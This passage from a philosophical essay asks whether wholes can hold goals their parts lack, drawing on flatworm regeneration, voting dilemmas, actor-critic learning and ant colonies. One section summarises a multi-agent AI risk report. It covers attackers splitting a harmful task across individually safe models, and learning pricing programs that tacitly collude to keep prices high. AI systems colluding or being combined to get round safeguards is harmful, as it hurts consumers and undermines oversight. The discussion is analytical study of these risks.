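These results show that a whole can acquire new tendencies through its own history, but they do not quite show a whole acquiring a goal of its own. The original weights define the problem throughout, and the network gets better at solving it. Watson judges the whole by how well its parts do what they already tended to do, so that he does not have to say what is good for the whole. By that measure, the runner is more of an agent than her cells only if they do better as parts of her, and catching her train counts only if it makes a difference to them.

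### Conditions that the whole imposes on its parts

In a third route, the whole changes the options of its parts, as in Levin's locked fridge. In *Bioelectric networks* (2023), he applies this to the body, where each level "deforms the energy landscape" for those below and above it. Someone who decides to raise an arm, for example, changes the voltage of their muscle cells, and the cells contract because they follow the same rule under new circumstances.

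Suppose all the weights in the three-unit network are 1 again, and unit 3 receives an extra signal of −3. Its total is then −1, so it turns off even though its rule and connections haven't changed. When the signal stops, it turns on again. A condition like this changes what a part does only while it lasts, unless it also leaves a lasting change in a state or a connection.

When the whole imposes such conditions on a muscle cell, the signal comes from a neuron, which is also a part, so the whole need not be something over and above its parts. Kim would say that the neurons do all the causing, and Levin's description does not refute him. But it correctly describes the situation of a single muscle cell, whose options depend on what the rest of the body is doing.

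The runner's goal probably changes by all three routes. On Tuesday the sight of the dog puts some of her neurons into different states. If a dog bit her years ago, the connections between other neurons have been different ever since. After she sees the dog, her leg muscles receive more signals, which changes the conditions for the mitochondria inside them.

### Flatworms with a second head

Planarians are flatworms that can regrow a whole body from a piece. If someone cuts off the head and tail, the trunk normally grows a new head at the front and a new tail at the back. *Long-range Neural and Gap Junction Protein-mediated Cues Control Polarity During Planarian Regeneration* (Oviedo, Morokuma and colleagues, 2009) describes experiments that disrupted the gap junctions between cells in pieces of *Dugesia japonica*. Heads with new brains grew where tails should have been, and the second head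 came back in later rounds of regeneration, even though nobody disturbed those rounds.

In *Long-Term, Stochastic Editing of Regenerative Anatomy via Targeting Endogenous Bioelectric Gradients* (2017), Durant, Morokuma and colleagues examined the effect more closely. They kept trunks from genetically identical worms for three days in octanol, a chemical that blocks gap junctions. The trunks then regrew in spring water, and they counted heads three weeks after the cut. About 25 percent had two heads, 72 percent looked normal, and the rest were eyeless and misshapen.

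The normal-looking worms seemed to have escaped the drug's effect. Durant and colleagues then cut them again, and also recut the two-headed ones. Their main results were:

| Worm before the cut | Treatment after the cut | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never treated | Octanol | Nearly 600 | 25% grew two heads |
| Two-headed | Plain water | 100 | All grew two heads |
| Normal-looking after octanol | Plain water | 155 | 23% grew two heads |
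| Normal-looking after octanol | Octanol again | 439 | 24.5% grew two heads |
| Normal-looking after octanol | Drug that makes cells more negative inside | 100 | 1% grew two heads |
| Two-headed | The same drug | 102 | 34% grew one head |

The most surprising result is in the third row, where almost a quarter of the worms grew a second head even though they had looked normal and were in plain water. *Gap Junctional Blockade Stochastically Induces Different Species-Specific Head Anatomies*, a paper on another flatworm, reports that octanol does not alter the worm's genetic sequences and is undetectable after a few hours of washing. The difference must therefore come from something other than the genes or leftover drug.

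Durant and colleagues found that the normal-looking treated worms matched untreated ones in their tissues, in the activity of several genes that mark heads and tails, and in the distribution of dividing stem cells. A voltage-sensitive dye showed a difference, however. In an untreated worm, cells near the head are less negative inside than cells near the tail. In the treated worms that later grew a second head, an area near the tail was also less negative.

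This comparison is limited because the dye shows only the outermost layers of cells. The analysis also concentrates on worms that went on to grow two heads, so it does not establish whether the same pattern occurs in those that kept growing one. The last row of the table is stronger evidence because the experimenters changed the voltage and the anatomy changed with it. The worms that returned to one head kept it through at least four more rounds of cutting, while every two-headed worm in the control group stayed two-headed. Voltage may not be the only factor. Pietak, Bischof and colleagues (2019) modelled the same process on a computer, tested the model's predictions, and found that the nervous system also helps determine which end becomes which.

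Chance is a poor explanation of the second heads in Durant's results. Two-headed worms do arise spontaneously in laboratory cultures, as Sluys and Stocchino (2017) pointed out in *Bipolarity in planarians is not induced by space travel*, part of a dispute over a single two-headed worm that came back from space. The reply, *Space travel has effects on planarian regeneration*, based its estimate of the normal rate on many thousands of *D. japonica* over 17 years and called for evidence that the species grows second heads as often as one time in 15. Neither side suggests a rate close to Durant's one in four.

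All three routes seem to be at work in the worms. Octanol temporarily closed connections between cells, and a different pattern of voltages remained after the drug had gone. That pattern changed the conditions for cells at the rear wound, which built a head. The genome stayed the same, so the cells presumably kept their basic repertoire, but new cells at the rear became brain and eyes instead of tail. If a cell's function is its contribution to the body, many cells did not keep to their functions. The parts that did were inside the cells, among the mitochondria and other machinery that both a head and a tail need.

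### A changed goal or a switch

Durant and colleagues say that the experiment changed the worm's "target morphology", the anatomy at which regrowth and remodelling stop. They also call the voltage pattern a bistable switch, one with two stable settings. The first description implies that the worm has a new goal, but a switch need not have any goal.

The two-headed form comes back after repeated cuts and even when the worm divides by itself, which is how these animals usually reproduce. This is weak evidence that the worm has a new goal. It meets part of the definition of a goal, because the worm reaches the same result from several starting points, but things without goals also restore a state after a disturbance. A ball in a bowl returns to the bottom from wherever someone releases it, and a bowl with two hollows gives the ball two stable resting places.

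A simple local rule could also explain the second head. If cells at a wound build a head when the voltage is less negative and a tail when it is more negative, each end of the trunk can follow the rule without any target for the whole body. Orseau and colleagues would call a system that follows such a rule a device. The rule does not explain how the cells build a complete head, which is much harder than following the rule, but cells in an ordinary worm do that too.

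The normal-looking worms are especially awkward for the first reading. If their hidden goal were to have two heads, three in four would not grow just one. Durant and colleagues also found that neighbouring pieces of the same worm could turn out differently. A latch has a similar indeterminate condition. Pulses along both *S* and *R* force both outputs to 0, and if the pulses end together, the result depends on which gate happens to respond faster. Nobody would say that the latch was aiming for either result. (The worms differ from the latch in that the odds stay about the same through later rounds of cutting.)

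The same drug made another flatworm species, *Girardia dorotocephala*, grow heads shaped like those of related species. According to Lab Manager's *Biologists Induce Flatworms to Grow Heads and Brains of Other Species*, the worms remodelled their heads into their original shape weeks after regrowth had finished. Because the worms corrected the result, the drug had changed their anatomy but not the target, whereas *D. japonica* does not correct its second head. A second head is not always passed on to offspring, however. *Spontaneous ectopic head formation enables reversal of the body axis polarity* reports no two-headed worms among the offspring of six two-headed microscopic flatworms.

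The heater shows how both readings can be true. Its latch is a switch with no goal, and the rest of the heater works towards whatever target the latch selects. In the worm, the voltage pattern could be the switch and regrowth the process that works towards a target. The experiments are good evidence for the switch, but they do not test whether regrowth works towards a target. That would require blocking the usual path of regrowth and seeing whether the cells still reach the target by another. The tadpoles whose displaced organs still formed a normal face are better evidence on that point.

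### The same form from different cells

Unlike the flatworms, whose anatomy changed while their genome did not, newts can keep the same anatomy when their cells change. In the 1940s, the biologist Gerhard Fankhauser studied newts with extra sets of chromosomes. Their cells were larger than normal, but the animals were about the usual size because they had fewer cells, and their organs kept their ordinary form. This work showed that a single bent cell can form a kidney tubule, and Watson lists the tubules' constant diameter among the more extraordinary achievements of living things.

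In the notation *M* = *m*(*s*), Fankhauser's newts have a different *s* but nearly the same *M*, which supervenience allows. The width of a tubule in other newts therefore predicts its width in this newt better than the size of this newt's cells does.

Some of the constancy may need no regulation, since an egg of ordinary size that divides into larger cells will have fewer of them. The tubules are harder to explain this way because their cells also changed shape, a change of means that the flatworm experiments do not show. Even so, we cannot tell from the newts where the target is or what form it takes. A chemical signal that spreads over a fixed distance might be enough.

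### A simulation of ageing

A whole may also drift from its target while its parts keep following the same rules. Pio-Lopez, Hartl and Levin (2025) propose in *Aging as a Loss of Goal-Directedness* that this is why bodies age. They hypothesize that an embryo's cells work together because they have a body to build, and that once it is built, the cells no longer share a goal and gradually stop working together.

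Researchers tested the idea on a grid of simulated cells. Each cell has a numerical state and a small neural network that reads the states of its neighbours and adjusts its own. Simulated evolution selected cells that together formed a target picture, such as a smiley face. After the cells completed the picture, it deteriorated, even without random noise or any programmed decline. Poor communication between cells and genetic damage sped this up but were not the main cause. Lost organs also left information in the surrounding tissue, and the right signals could restore the organs from it.

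The simulation shows that decay can occur without damage, but the result depends heavily on what evolution rewarded. Cells were selected for building the picture, not for maintaining it. Pio-Lopez and colleagues mention an earlier study with similar grids, in which the patterns kept growing out of control unless the cells were also trained to regenerate. If the rules that produce the picture also go on to change it, the picture was a passing stage rather than a set point that the cells restored. In that case, it is misleading to say that the collective lost its goal when it completed the picture, because it never had the goal of keeping it.

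Real bodies differ because natural selection favours animals that stay in working order at least until they have reproduced, so it selects for maintenance as well as building. Pio-Lopez and colleagues can accept some of this, because they expect local renewal to continue for a time after the wider coordination has gone. But only experiments on animals can show whether this kind of drift contributes much to ageing.

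### How much the parts must leave open

In *Are Biological Systems More Intelligent Than Artificial Intelligence?*, Michael Timothy Bennett (2024) proves that the adaptability of a higher layer cannot exceed a limit set by the layer below. He calls this theorem the Law of the Stack, and it seems to count against the idea that parts are fixed.

Each layer has a finite vocabulary of conditions that may or may not hold, such as "this channel is open". A statement is a set of these conditions that can all hold together. A policy is the statement a layer commits to, and its weakness is the number of statements that contain all its conditions, counting the policy itself. A weaker policy leaves more undecided. With three compatible conditions, a policy that commits to none of them has a weakness of 8. Committing to one, two or all three reduces this to 4, 2 or 1.

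The statements that a layer's policy leaves open become the vocabulary of the layer above, with at most one new condition for each. A vocabulary of *n* conditions allows at most 2ⁿ statements, which gives the theorem:

*W*(higher) ≤ 2^*W*(lower).

*W*(lower) is the weakness of the lower layer's policy, and *W*(higher) is the greatest weakness a policy in the higher layer can have while still doing its task correctly. (Bennett writes the left side as the task's "utility" plus the number of its correct outputs, which is the same quantity.) In the example, the limit is 256 if the lower layer commits to nothing, and falls to 16, 4 and 2 as the layer commits to more.

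Bennett concludes that a higher layer can become more adaptable only if the policy below it becomes weaker. This follows only if the higher layer has already reached its limit, which will seldom happen because the limit grows so quickly with the number of statements the lower policy leaves open. With just 100 statements open, the limit is about 10³⁰.

The theorem also concerns how much a lower layer leaves open, not whether its rule can change. A NOR gate never changes its rule, yet engineers can build any digital logic circuit from NOR gates alone. Bennett argues more broadly that living things adapt more efficiently than current AI because their lower layers adapt too, whereas a computer's hardware stays fixed. He supports this with comparisons, such as armies whose commanders set an aim and let the units on the spot choose the method, but he calls these thought experiments, not proof.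 The theorem alone does not establish the broader claim, because a fixed layer can still leave much open.

His treatment of collectives applies more directly to the runner. A collective can adopt only a policy that suits all its parts. If one cell can follow policies *a*, *b* or *c*, and another can follow *b*, *c* or *d*, the pair can adopt *b* or *c*. Restricting the first cell to *a* leaves the pair with no common policy, while giving either cell a wider range may give the pair more choice. On this account, the runner can change her goal so easily partly because her mitochondria restrict it so little. The ATP they make will power a run towards a train or away from a dog.

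## Whether a whole can have a goal that none of its parts represents

Nothing in the runner's mitochondria records whether she is chasing a train or escaping from a dog, although some neurons in her brain presumably do. Step 5 of the argument says that larger agents may have goals that their parts "do not represent", and this could mean any of the following:

- No part holds the goal as its own. Some parts may know about it, but none of them is pursuing it for itself.
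- No part carries information about it. Nobody could find out what the goal is by examining one part alone.
- No part could carry that information, because none is complex enough.

Each claim implies the one above it. All of them are false if a part can be any size, because the runner without her left little toe is a part of the runner and wants to catch the train. The claims become interesting only once the whole is divided into specific parts, such as cells.

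Whether a part could carry the information about a whole's goal depends largely on how many states the part has. A part with two distinguishable states can distinguish at most two goals. The heater with one latch has two targets, so the output of a single logic gate is enough to show which one it is working towards. If an engineer adds a second latch, so that the two together select 16, 18, 20 or 22 degrees, each gate's output rules out only half of the targets. With only two states, no gate could represent the heater's target in full, but two gates, one from each latch, represent it together.

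So even the strongest version of step 5 is true of some systems. The earlier examples differ in how far they support it:

| Whole and parts | Does a part hold the goal as its own? | Does a part carry information about it? | Could one part carry all of it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heater with two targets, and its gates | No | Yes | Yes |
| Heater with four targets, and its gates | No | Only half of it | No |
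| Runner, and her cells | Probably not | Some neurons probably carry a little of it | Probably not |
| Termite colony, and its termites | Probably not | No termite has a picture of the finished mound | Probably not |

### Workers who adopt a project they all reject

In human groups the parts can certainly represent goals, so a goal that no member shares is more surprising there. The best-known case comes from Pettit (2003), in *Groups with Minds of Their Own*. The employees of a company also own it, and they have to decide whether to give up a pay rise and spend the money on protection against electric shocks. They agree that this makes sense only if the danger is serious, the protection would work, and they can bear the loss of pay. Three of them judge as follows:

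| Worker | Is the danger serious? | Would the protection work? | Is the loss bearable? | Give up the rise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| B | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| C | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

If they vote on the project itself, all three reject it. If a chairperson instead takes a vote on each condition and derives the decision from the results, every condition passes by two votes to one, and the company adopts a project that none of the three supports.

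The example needs at least three conditions. If a majority accepts a condition, fewer than half of the members reject it. With only two such conditions, there are fewer rejections in total than members, so at least one member must accept both. In the court cases where legal scholars first noticed the problem, judges had to establish two things before finding a defendant liable, and one judge out of three always agreed with the verdict that the separate votes produced.

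A group could avoid the problem by always voting on the final question. Pettit thinks that groups with a lasting purpose can't do this for long, because their earlier decisions limit the later ones. Suppose a political party votes in March not to raise taxes and in June to spend more on defence. In September, a majority also wants to spend more on everything else. Each member's views may be consistent, since different members make up each majority, but the party would be promising something impossible if it followed all three. To remain credible, it has to overrule the majority on at least one. Christian List and Pettit proved an impossibility theorem about this conflict between following the members' views and keeping the group's views consistent.

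Pettit concludes that a group which keeps its judgements consistent in this way has intentions of its own. Once the chairperson has counted the votes, the company intends to give up the pay rise, though no worker yet intends that it should. The workers form their intentions to go along with the decision afterwards, because of it. This is a counterexample to Anthony Quinton's view that ascribing an attitude to a group is just a way of ascribing it to all or most of its members. The company's intention still supervenes on facts about the workers. Workers with the same opinions could reach the opposite decision if they accepted a different voting procedure, but their readiness to accept a procedure is also a fact about them.

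When the vote is counted, no worker holds the company's goal as their own. But the claim that none of them carries information about it is true only until the chairperson announces the result to them all. They also need to know the goal, because if the supplier of the safety equipment goes bankrupt, somebody has to look for another one and must know what the company is trying to buy. The definition of a goal requires that it can be pursued by different means, and a human group can hardly do that if none of its members knows what the goal is.

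The workers also hold something close to the group's goal, since each is willing to do whatever the procedure selects. Without that willingness, any one of them could stop the project with one insincere vote, and all three want it to fail. Worker A, for example, could falsely vote that the danger is not serious, and that condition would then lose by two votes to one. The company therefore adopts the goal only if its members care more about following the procedure honestly than about the outcome.

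*What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency* reports an empirical test of whether the dilemma commits social scientists to believing in group minds. It finds no discontinuity between the attitudes of groups and their members, and concludes that the theory of combining judgements is about how to design institutions, not about what exists. Pettit's table still proves that the mismatch is possible. The test bears on the separate question of whether anyone needs the idea of a group mind to explain what groups do, which probably matters more for his conclusion.

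### An actor, a critic and a reward

A common type of learning program consists of an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which predicts how much reward each action will bring. The actor's goal is to get the highest prediction from the critic, and the critic's goal is to predict accurately. Neither has the goal of getting the most reward, but the pair seems to. Jørgensen and colleagues use a version with a single decision to show how a whole can have a goal that neither part has.

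Suppose the actor can pull one of two levers. The first lights a lamp 20 percent of the time, and the second lights it 70 percent of the time. The program receives a reward 90 percent of the time when the lamp is on and 10 percent of the time when it is off. If *s* is the chance that a lever lights the lamp, and *r*₁ and *r*₀ are the chances of a reward with the lamp on and off, the critic's best prediction for that lever is

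*Q* = *s* × *r*₁ + (1 − *s*) × *r*₀.

This gives 0.26 for the first lever and 0.66 for the second, so the actor pulls the second. If someone changes the rules so that the reward usually comes when the lamp is off, and the critic adjusts, the predictions become 0.74 and 0.34, so the actor pulls the first lever. In both cases the pair gets the highest reward available.

Getting high rewards isn't the actor's own goal. If the critic is frozen before the rules change, its predictions stay at 0.26 and 0.66, and the actor keeps pulling the second lever even though it now brings a reward only 34 percent of the time. By its own standard, the actor is still doing as well as it can. High rewards aren't the critic's goal either, because it does perfectly well with a lever that never gives a reward, as long as it predicts this.

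The critic carries information about the goal, since its prediction for a lever is the expected reward. But that information guides the actor's behaviour, not the critic's own. If representing a goal means both carrying information about it and guiding one's own behaviour by that information, neither part represents the goal, because the critic meets only the first condition and the actor only the second. A programmer could build either part to meet both.

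Jørgensen and colleagues give the critic accurate predictions for both levers, but the critic's goal does not ensure this accuracy, because the critic is scored only on the lever that the actor pulls. Suppose the actor pulls the first lever, and the critic correctly predicts 0.26 for it but wrongly predicts 0 for the second. The critic's error is not penalised, the actor has no reason to switch, and the pair stays at 0.26 when it could get 0.66. A real program would have to try the second lever from time to time to learn its reward. Even if each part pursues its own goal perfectly, therefore, the pair does not maximise reward unless something also makes the critic learn about the actions that the actor does not take.

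### When several agents count as one

Zachary Kenton and colleagues had suggested that one could draw the actor and critic as a single agent, but gave no argument for it. The difficulty was that a standard test of incentives, applied to each part separately, detects no incentive to influence the lamp, although the pair chooses levers by their effect on it. Jørgensen and colleagues justify the single-agent view using causal abstraction, a theory of when a simple causal model is faithful to a more detailed one.

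Each variable in the simple model summarises one or more variables in the detailed model, and no two of them summarise the same one. A rule τ translates the values of the detailed variables into values of the simple ones. Another rule ω translates interventions, such as a change in the chance that a lever lights the lamp. The simple model is a valid abstraction if

*P*[τ(*V*) after *y*] = *P*′[*V*′ after ω(*y*)]

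for every intervention *y* that the translation covers. Here *V* and *P* are the variables and probabilities of the detailed model, and *V*′ and *P*′ are those of the simple one. One can intervene on the parts, work out what happens and then summarise it, or one can translate the intervention first and work out what happens in the simple model, and the answers must agree.

The simple model of the learning program contains a lever, a lamp and a reward, with one agent that pulls the lever to get the highest reward. However someone changes the probabilities in the detailed model, both models give the same choice of lever, so the abstraction is valid. The simple model leaves out the critic, so nothing in it corresponds to freezing the critic. "The pair maximises reward" therefore holds when the pair's circumstances change, but it doesn't describe what happens when someone tampers with the pair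 itself.

Sharing a goal is not enough to make two agents into one. Jørgensen and colleagues give an example in which two players each choose 0 or 1. Each gets 2 points if both choose 1, 1 point if both choose 0, and nothing if their choices differ. A single agent controlling both choices would always choose 1 for both, but two separate players can get stuck at 0 because neither gains by switching alone. The two-player model therefore has two stable results while the single-agent model has one, so treating the pair as one agent is not a valid abstraction. It becomes valid if each player assumes the other will adapt, because both then choose 1. In this example every part has the goal, but whether the whole reliably pursues it depends on how the parts reason about each other.

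### What follows if the parts never change their rules

The original argument combines parts that always follow the same rule with a whole that changes what it pursues. Jørgensen and colleagues prove a proposition that limits this combination. It concerns non-trivial agents, which, as defined earlier, respond differently to the same observations in at least two contexts. Suppose a simple model is a valid abstraction of a detailed one, and that for every setting of the rules in the simple model some intervention on the parts produces it. A decision-maker in the simple model can't be a non-trivial agent if

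1. the translation of what it observes loses no detail, so that different observations in the detailed model always remain different in the simple one, and
2. each of the parts that make up the decision-maker follows the same rule in every context.

Interventions on the parts' surroundings can produce every context in the simple model. The parts follow the same rules in each context, so they always respond to a given observation in the same way. Because the translation keeps different observations apart, the decision-maker in the simple model must also respond in the same way in every context, so its policy never changes.

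An example shows why the translation must not lose detail. A switch turns the heating on whenever a room is below 18 degrees, but an observer records only whether the room is "cool" (below 21) or "warm". In a barn where cool rooms are at about 10 degrees, the switch always turns the heating on when a room is cool. In a flat where cool rooms are at about 20 degrees, it never does. The observer sees two policies for cool rooms, although the switch follows the same rule in both buildings.

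Step 1 guarantees that atoms keep the same rules. So if the runner is a non-trivial agent, any model that shows this must leave out some detail about what reaches her. Ordinary descriptions do leave out such detail. For example, "a dog is coming" covers an enormous number of different arrangements of light and air. The proposition therefore doesn't rule out that she is a non-trivial agent made of atoms, but it implies that her policy changes only in a description that groups many different inputs together. This is good support for the view that agency, at least in this sense, depends on the description.

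The proposition does not apply to the actor and critic, because the actor changes its action when the critic's predictions change. It also does not settle whether a whole could have a goal with one best policy that never varies. Jørgensen and colleagues present it as a first example of a result that rules out agency at a higher level, and they would like a fuller theory.

### Five countries and a thousand citizens

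Groups will seldom match a single-agent model exactly, so Jørgensen and colleagues also tested how well such a model can predict a simulated group. Each of five countries decides how much to pollute. The 1,000 citizens like some pollution in their own country, because it comes with economic benefits, but dislike too much of it and dislike a high world total. A citizen's utility is

*aq* − *bq*² − *dQ*²,

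where *q* is the country's pollution, *Q* is the world total, and *a*, *b* and *d* differ between citizens. The simple model treats each country as one agent with a utility of the same form and its own numbers *A*, *B* and *D*. A country's best choice is then

*q* = *A*/(2*B*) − (*D*/*B*)*Q*.

The experimenters changed the citizens' taste for pollution, as a tax or a campaign might, and trained a neural network on 1,000 such changes to predict how what the countries want would change. They then compared its predictions with the simulated outcomes of 500 new changes, under three ways a country might decide. In the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves method, citizens report their preferences, a system of payments makes it in their interest to report honestly, and the country picks the pollution level with the highest total utility. The errors are totals across the five countries.

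| How countries decide | Error when countries are modelled as agents | Error when predicting no change | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey–Clarke–Groves | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% better |
| Median of the citizens' votes | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% better |
| One citizen, picked at random, decides | 5.077 | 4.645 | 9.3% worse |

The first method succeeds because adding up utilities of this form gives another utility of the same form. Each country is therefore exactly an agent, and the remaining error comes from training the network. No such argument applies to the median, so its low error is more informative.

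The most interesting case for step 5 is the one where a randomly picked citizen decides alone. That citizen has exactly the country's goal, yet this is the case where modelling the country as a single agent fails, presumably because a citizen with different tastes may be in charge next time. Under the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves method, the country's goal is the sum of everyone's preferences. Probably no citizen has exactly those preferences, but the model works almost perfectly. Whether a group has a stable goal is therefore a different question from whether any member shares that goal.

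Jørgensen and colleagues call the study a proof of concept and chose simple assumptions over realistic ones. Its main weakness is that it compares the model with a prediction that nothing will change, which is a low standard. A network that predicted pollution directly from the citizens' tastes, without modelling countries with goals, might have done just as well. To show that the countries' goals improve the predictions, one would have to compare the model with one that has no goals, as Orseau and colleagues did with their agents and devices.

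### Two players who toss coins

Vanessa Kosoy, another researcher on the theory of agents, responded to Kulveit's call for a theory of agents made of agents with a deliberately simple model. In it, an agent makes a decision *d*\* from a set of possible decisions, and the outcome depends on the decision and on the state of the world. One can ascribe intent to the agent if there are some beliefs and some utility function *u* that make its decision better than all the others:

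E[*u* | *d*\*] > E[*u* | *d*] for every other decision *d*.

The beliefs can include that the world will respond to the decision. A constant utility function does not count, because *d*\* has to be the only best decision. The other members of a group are part of the world for any one member, but not for the group as a whole, because their decisions are part of the group's decision.

Suppose two players, with nobody else involved, each choose heads, tails or a coin toss, and both choose to toss. Each can have a good reason. If the first wants the results to match but believes that the second will do the opposite of any definite choice she makes, she expects to lose for certain with heads or tails and to have an even chance with a toss. If the second wants the results to differ but believes that the first will copy any definite choice he makes, tossing is best for him too.

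The pair has no such reason to toss. When both players toss, each of the four results has a probability of 1/4, so the pair's expected utility is the average of the four utilities. That average can't exceed the highest of them, so whatever the pair wants, some definite pair of choices is at least as good as tossing. Tossing is therefore never the only best choice, and one can't ascribe collective intent to the pair. If both players choose heads, one can ascribe collective intent to them, because their choice is the only best one under a utility of 1 for two heads and 0 for everything else.

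This conclusion depends on there being no outsiders. If a third person tried to guess the results of both tosses, and the pair wanted to prevent this, tossing both coins could be the pair's only best decision. Still, the example shows that every part can have intent without the whole having it.

Under these definitions, whenever one can ascribe a goal to the whole, one can ascribe the same goal to each part that makes a decision. Suppose a pair's joint decision is better than every alternative according to some utility function. Suppose also that the first player has that utility function and correctly believes what the second will do. Any other choice by the first player would lead to a worse joint decision, so her actual choice is better for her than any alternative. The same reasoning works for the second player, and for groups of any size.

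This mainly shows how little this kind of ascription requires, although it seems to refute step 4. It would let us say that each mitochondrion in the runner's legs intends to catch the train, believing that the rest of her will do its share. The intention fits because the model covers a single decision in a single situation. Jørgensen and colleagues require an agent to respond well in every context, which lets us tell the actor's goal from the pair's. Pursuing predicted reward and pursuing real reward lead to different actions only when the critic is inaccurate. Similarly, a mitochondrion makes ATP even when there is no train, so its behavior across contexts doesn't fit an intention to catch one.

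### Pooled preferences

A group's goal can also be a compromise between goals that its members do hold. In *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, where an agent is a probability distribution and its utility for an outcome is the logarithm of the probability, the authors ask when every member gains from such a compromise. If *P* is the group's distribution and *P*ᵢ is a member's own, the member is better off in the group when

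E_*P*[log *P*ᵢ] > E_*P*ᵢ[log *P*ᵢ].

The left side is the member's average utility when outcomes follow the group's distribution, and the right side is its average utility when they follow the member's own distribution.

With only two outcomes, two members whose probabilities differ can't both gain. Suppose Ann and Bob are choosing between Italian and Thai restaurants. Ann gives Italian a probability of 0.6, and Bob gives it 0.8. With equal weights, the group's probability is about 0.71. Both prefer Italian, so Ann gains because the group chooses it more often than she would alone, and Bob loses because the group chooses it less often than he would. If they preferred different restaurants, both would lose.

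With three or more outcomes everyone can gain. Suppose the options now include an Indian restaurant:

| | Italian | Thai | Indian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Bob | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| The group | 0.9375 | 0.03125 | 0.03125 |

The last row comes from multiplying the two probabilities in each column, taking the square root, which gives 0.90, 0.03 and 0.03, and dividing by the sum of the three roots. Ann's average utility rises from about −0.358, when she picks restaurants at random in proportion to how much she likes them, to −0.318 with the group's choices, and so does Bob's. The group goes more often to the restaurant they both like best and less often to the one that only one of them likes at all. Each of them would do better still, at about −0.105, by always choosing Italian. The group's advantage over a member choosing at random is that it is a little more decisive.

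Whether some members can gain without any losing depends on how their probabilities are combined. Taking a weighted average instead of multiplying makes this impossible, however many outcomes there are. Averaging is equivalent to picking a member at random and letting that member decide, which was also the method that worked worst in the voting study. The averaged distribution is at least as spread out as the members' distributions are on average, and the members do not benefit from having their choices spread out.

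A group that pools its members' probabilities by multiplying them can't adopt a project that every member rejects, because if every member finds one outcome more probable than another, so does the group. Pettit's company adopted such a project by voting on reasons, which the pool does not contain. But the pooled group can have a favourite that isn't any member's favourite. If Ann gives the three restaurants 0.50, 0.45 and 0.05, and Bob gives them 0.05, 0.45 and 0.50, the middle one becomes the group's favourite, at about 0.59. By the paper's measure, both are worse off in this group. Each member's probabilities still carry a good deal of information about the group's favourite, since it is a close second for both.

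Other results in the paper limit these benefits. Some sets of agents can't form a group that benefits all of them, whatever weights they use. When an agent gains by joining a group, the subagents inside it may still lose, as a department might lose when its firm enters a profitable merger.

The paper also proves that one can split any agent into any number of different subagents whose pool gives back the original. So being able to describe a system as a pool of subagents is no evidence that it contains them. The paper acknowledges that, for neural networks, the components in its model need not correspond to any identifiable part of the trained network.

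### New goals and new abilities in groups of AI systems

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* lists "emergent agency" as a risk, meaning qualitatively new goals or capabilities that arise from combining systems that are innocuous on their own. It treats emergent capabilities and emergent goals separately. A group has an emergent capability if it can do something that no member can do alone, and an emergent goal if it tends to bring about something that no member aims at. Only an emergent goal would be an instance of step 5.

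Some of the research it cites in support is about capabilities. Erik Jones and others showed in 2024 that an attacker can misuse a combination of AI models that are each safe alone, by dividing a harmful task into smaller ones and giving each to the model best suited to it. The combination can do what no single model would do, but the goal comes from the attacker, who knows what it is.

The evidence for emergent goals is less direct. The termite mound is an analogy from biology. Actor-critic systems are real AI systems in which neither part pursues the reward, but programmers designed the two parts to pursue it together, so the goal did not arise on its own.

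An experiment with pricing programs, which the report also cites, comes closer to showing a goal that belongs only to the whole. In 2020 the economist Emilio Calvano and others let two simple learning programs set prices in a simulated market. Without communicating, the programs learned to charge more than they would have under ordinary competition. When the experimenters made one of them cut its price, the programs went through a short price war and then gradually returned to the high price. The pair restores a condition after a disturbance, as a system with a set point does, although no programmer gave either program the goal of keeping prices high. Each program does carry information about the high price, because its learned rules include how to respond when the other departs from it. But each program's pursuit of its own profit may be enough to explain both the price war and the return.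 If so, ascribing a further goal to the pair summarises their behaviour without explaining any more of it.

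## Experiments on groups that choose differently from their members

Ants of the genus *Temnothorax* live in small cavities, such as cracks in rocks and hollow acorns. A colony that loses its nest has to choose another, and a worker on her own can choose one too, so experimenters can set a colony and its members the same task. They can rarely do this with other wholes and parts; they cannot, for example, give a single neuron the problems that a brain solves.

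### A decoy that misleads single ants

The ants prefer a dark nest with a narrow entrance. Suppose nest A is dark but has a wide entrance, nest B has a narrow entrance but is bright, and an ant picks each about half the time. An experimenter then adds a decoy with the same wide entrance as A and a brightness halfway between A and B. The decoy is worse than A because it is brighter and otherwise the same. It is not clearly worse than B because, although its entrance is wider, it is darker.

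A chooser that judged each nest on its own merits would not choose A more often when the decoy was added. Economists call this regularity, the condition that adding an option never makes an existing one more popular. An ant that picked A 50 times in 100 without the decoy and 60 times with it would violate regularity. People and other animals often violate it, apparently because they compare options, and A looks good beside something similar but worse.

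Edwards and Pratt (2009), in *Rationality in collective decision-making by ant colonies*, gave whole *Temnothorax* colonies a choice of this kind and found no effect of the decoy. This is not because individual ants are immune to decoys. In *Emergence of group rationality from irrational individuals* (2011), Sasaki and Pratt found that the decoy shifted the preferences of lone workers but not those of colonies. A larger number of options also impairs lone workers, who choose much less well between four good nests and four poor ones than between one of each. Colonies do equally well with both sets.

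Stephen Pratt, who worked on both decoy experiments, thinks that colonies benefit from their members' ignorance. He explains in Scientific American's *Mindless Collectives Better at Rational Decision-Making Than Brainy Individuals* that an ant in a colony typically knows of only one nest, so she cannot make the comparison that would mislead her. This limits what the experiments prove, because the lone ants saw all the nests and most ants in a colony do not. Still, the colony has a consistent preference between A and B, while many of its members have none because they have never seen both.

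### How a colony settles on a nest

The colony's choice comes about roughly as follows.

1. Scouts search the area. A scout who finds a cavity inspects it and waits before recruiting anyone, and the better the cavity, the shorter her wait.
2. She then leads another active ant to it. The recruit inspects the cavity for herself and may start recruiting too.
3. Once enough ants favour the site, a number that biologists call a quorum, the recruiters stop leading other ants and start carrying them, which is much faster. They bring over the rest of the colony, most of which took no part in the search.

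Suppose the number of ants at a good site doubles every 10 minutes, the number at a poorer site doubles every 15, and the quorum is 16 ants. If one scout finds each site at the same time, the good site reaches the quorum after 40 minutes, when the poorer one has only about 6 ants. Recruitment turns a modest difference in speed into a large difference in numbers, without any ant comparing the sites. But if a scout finds the poorer site 30 minutes before anyone finds the good one, the poorer site reaches the quorum first, at 60 minutes, when the good site would need another 10.

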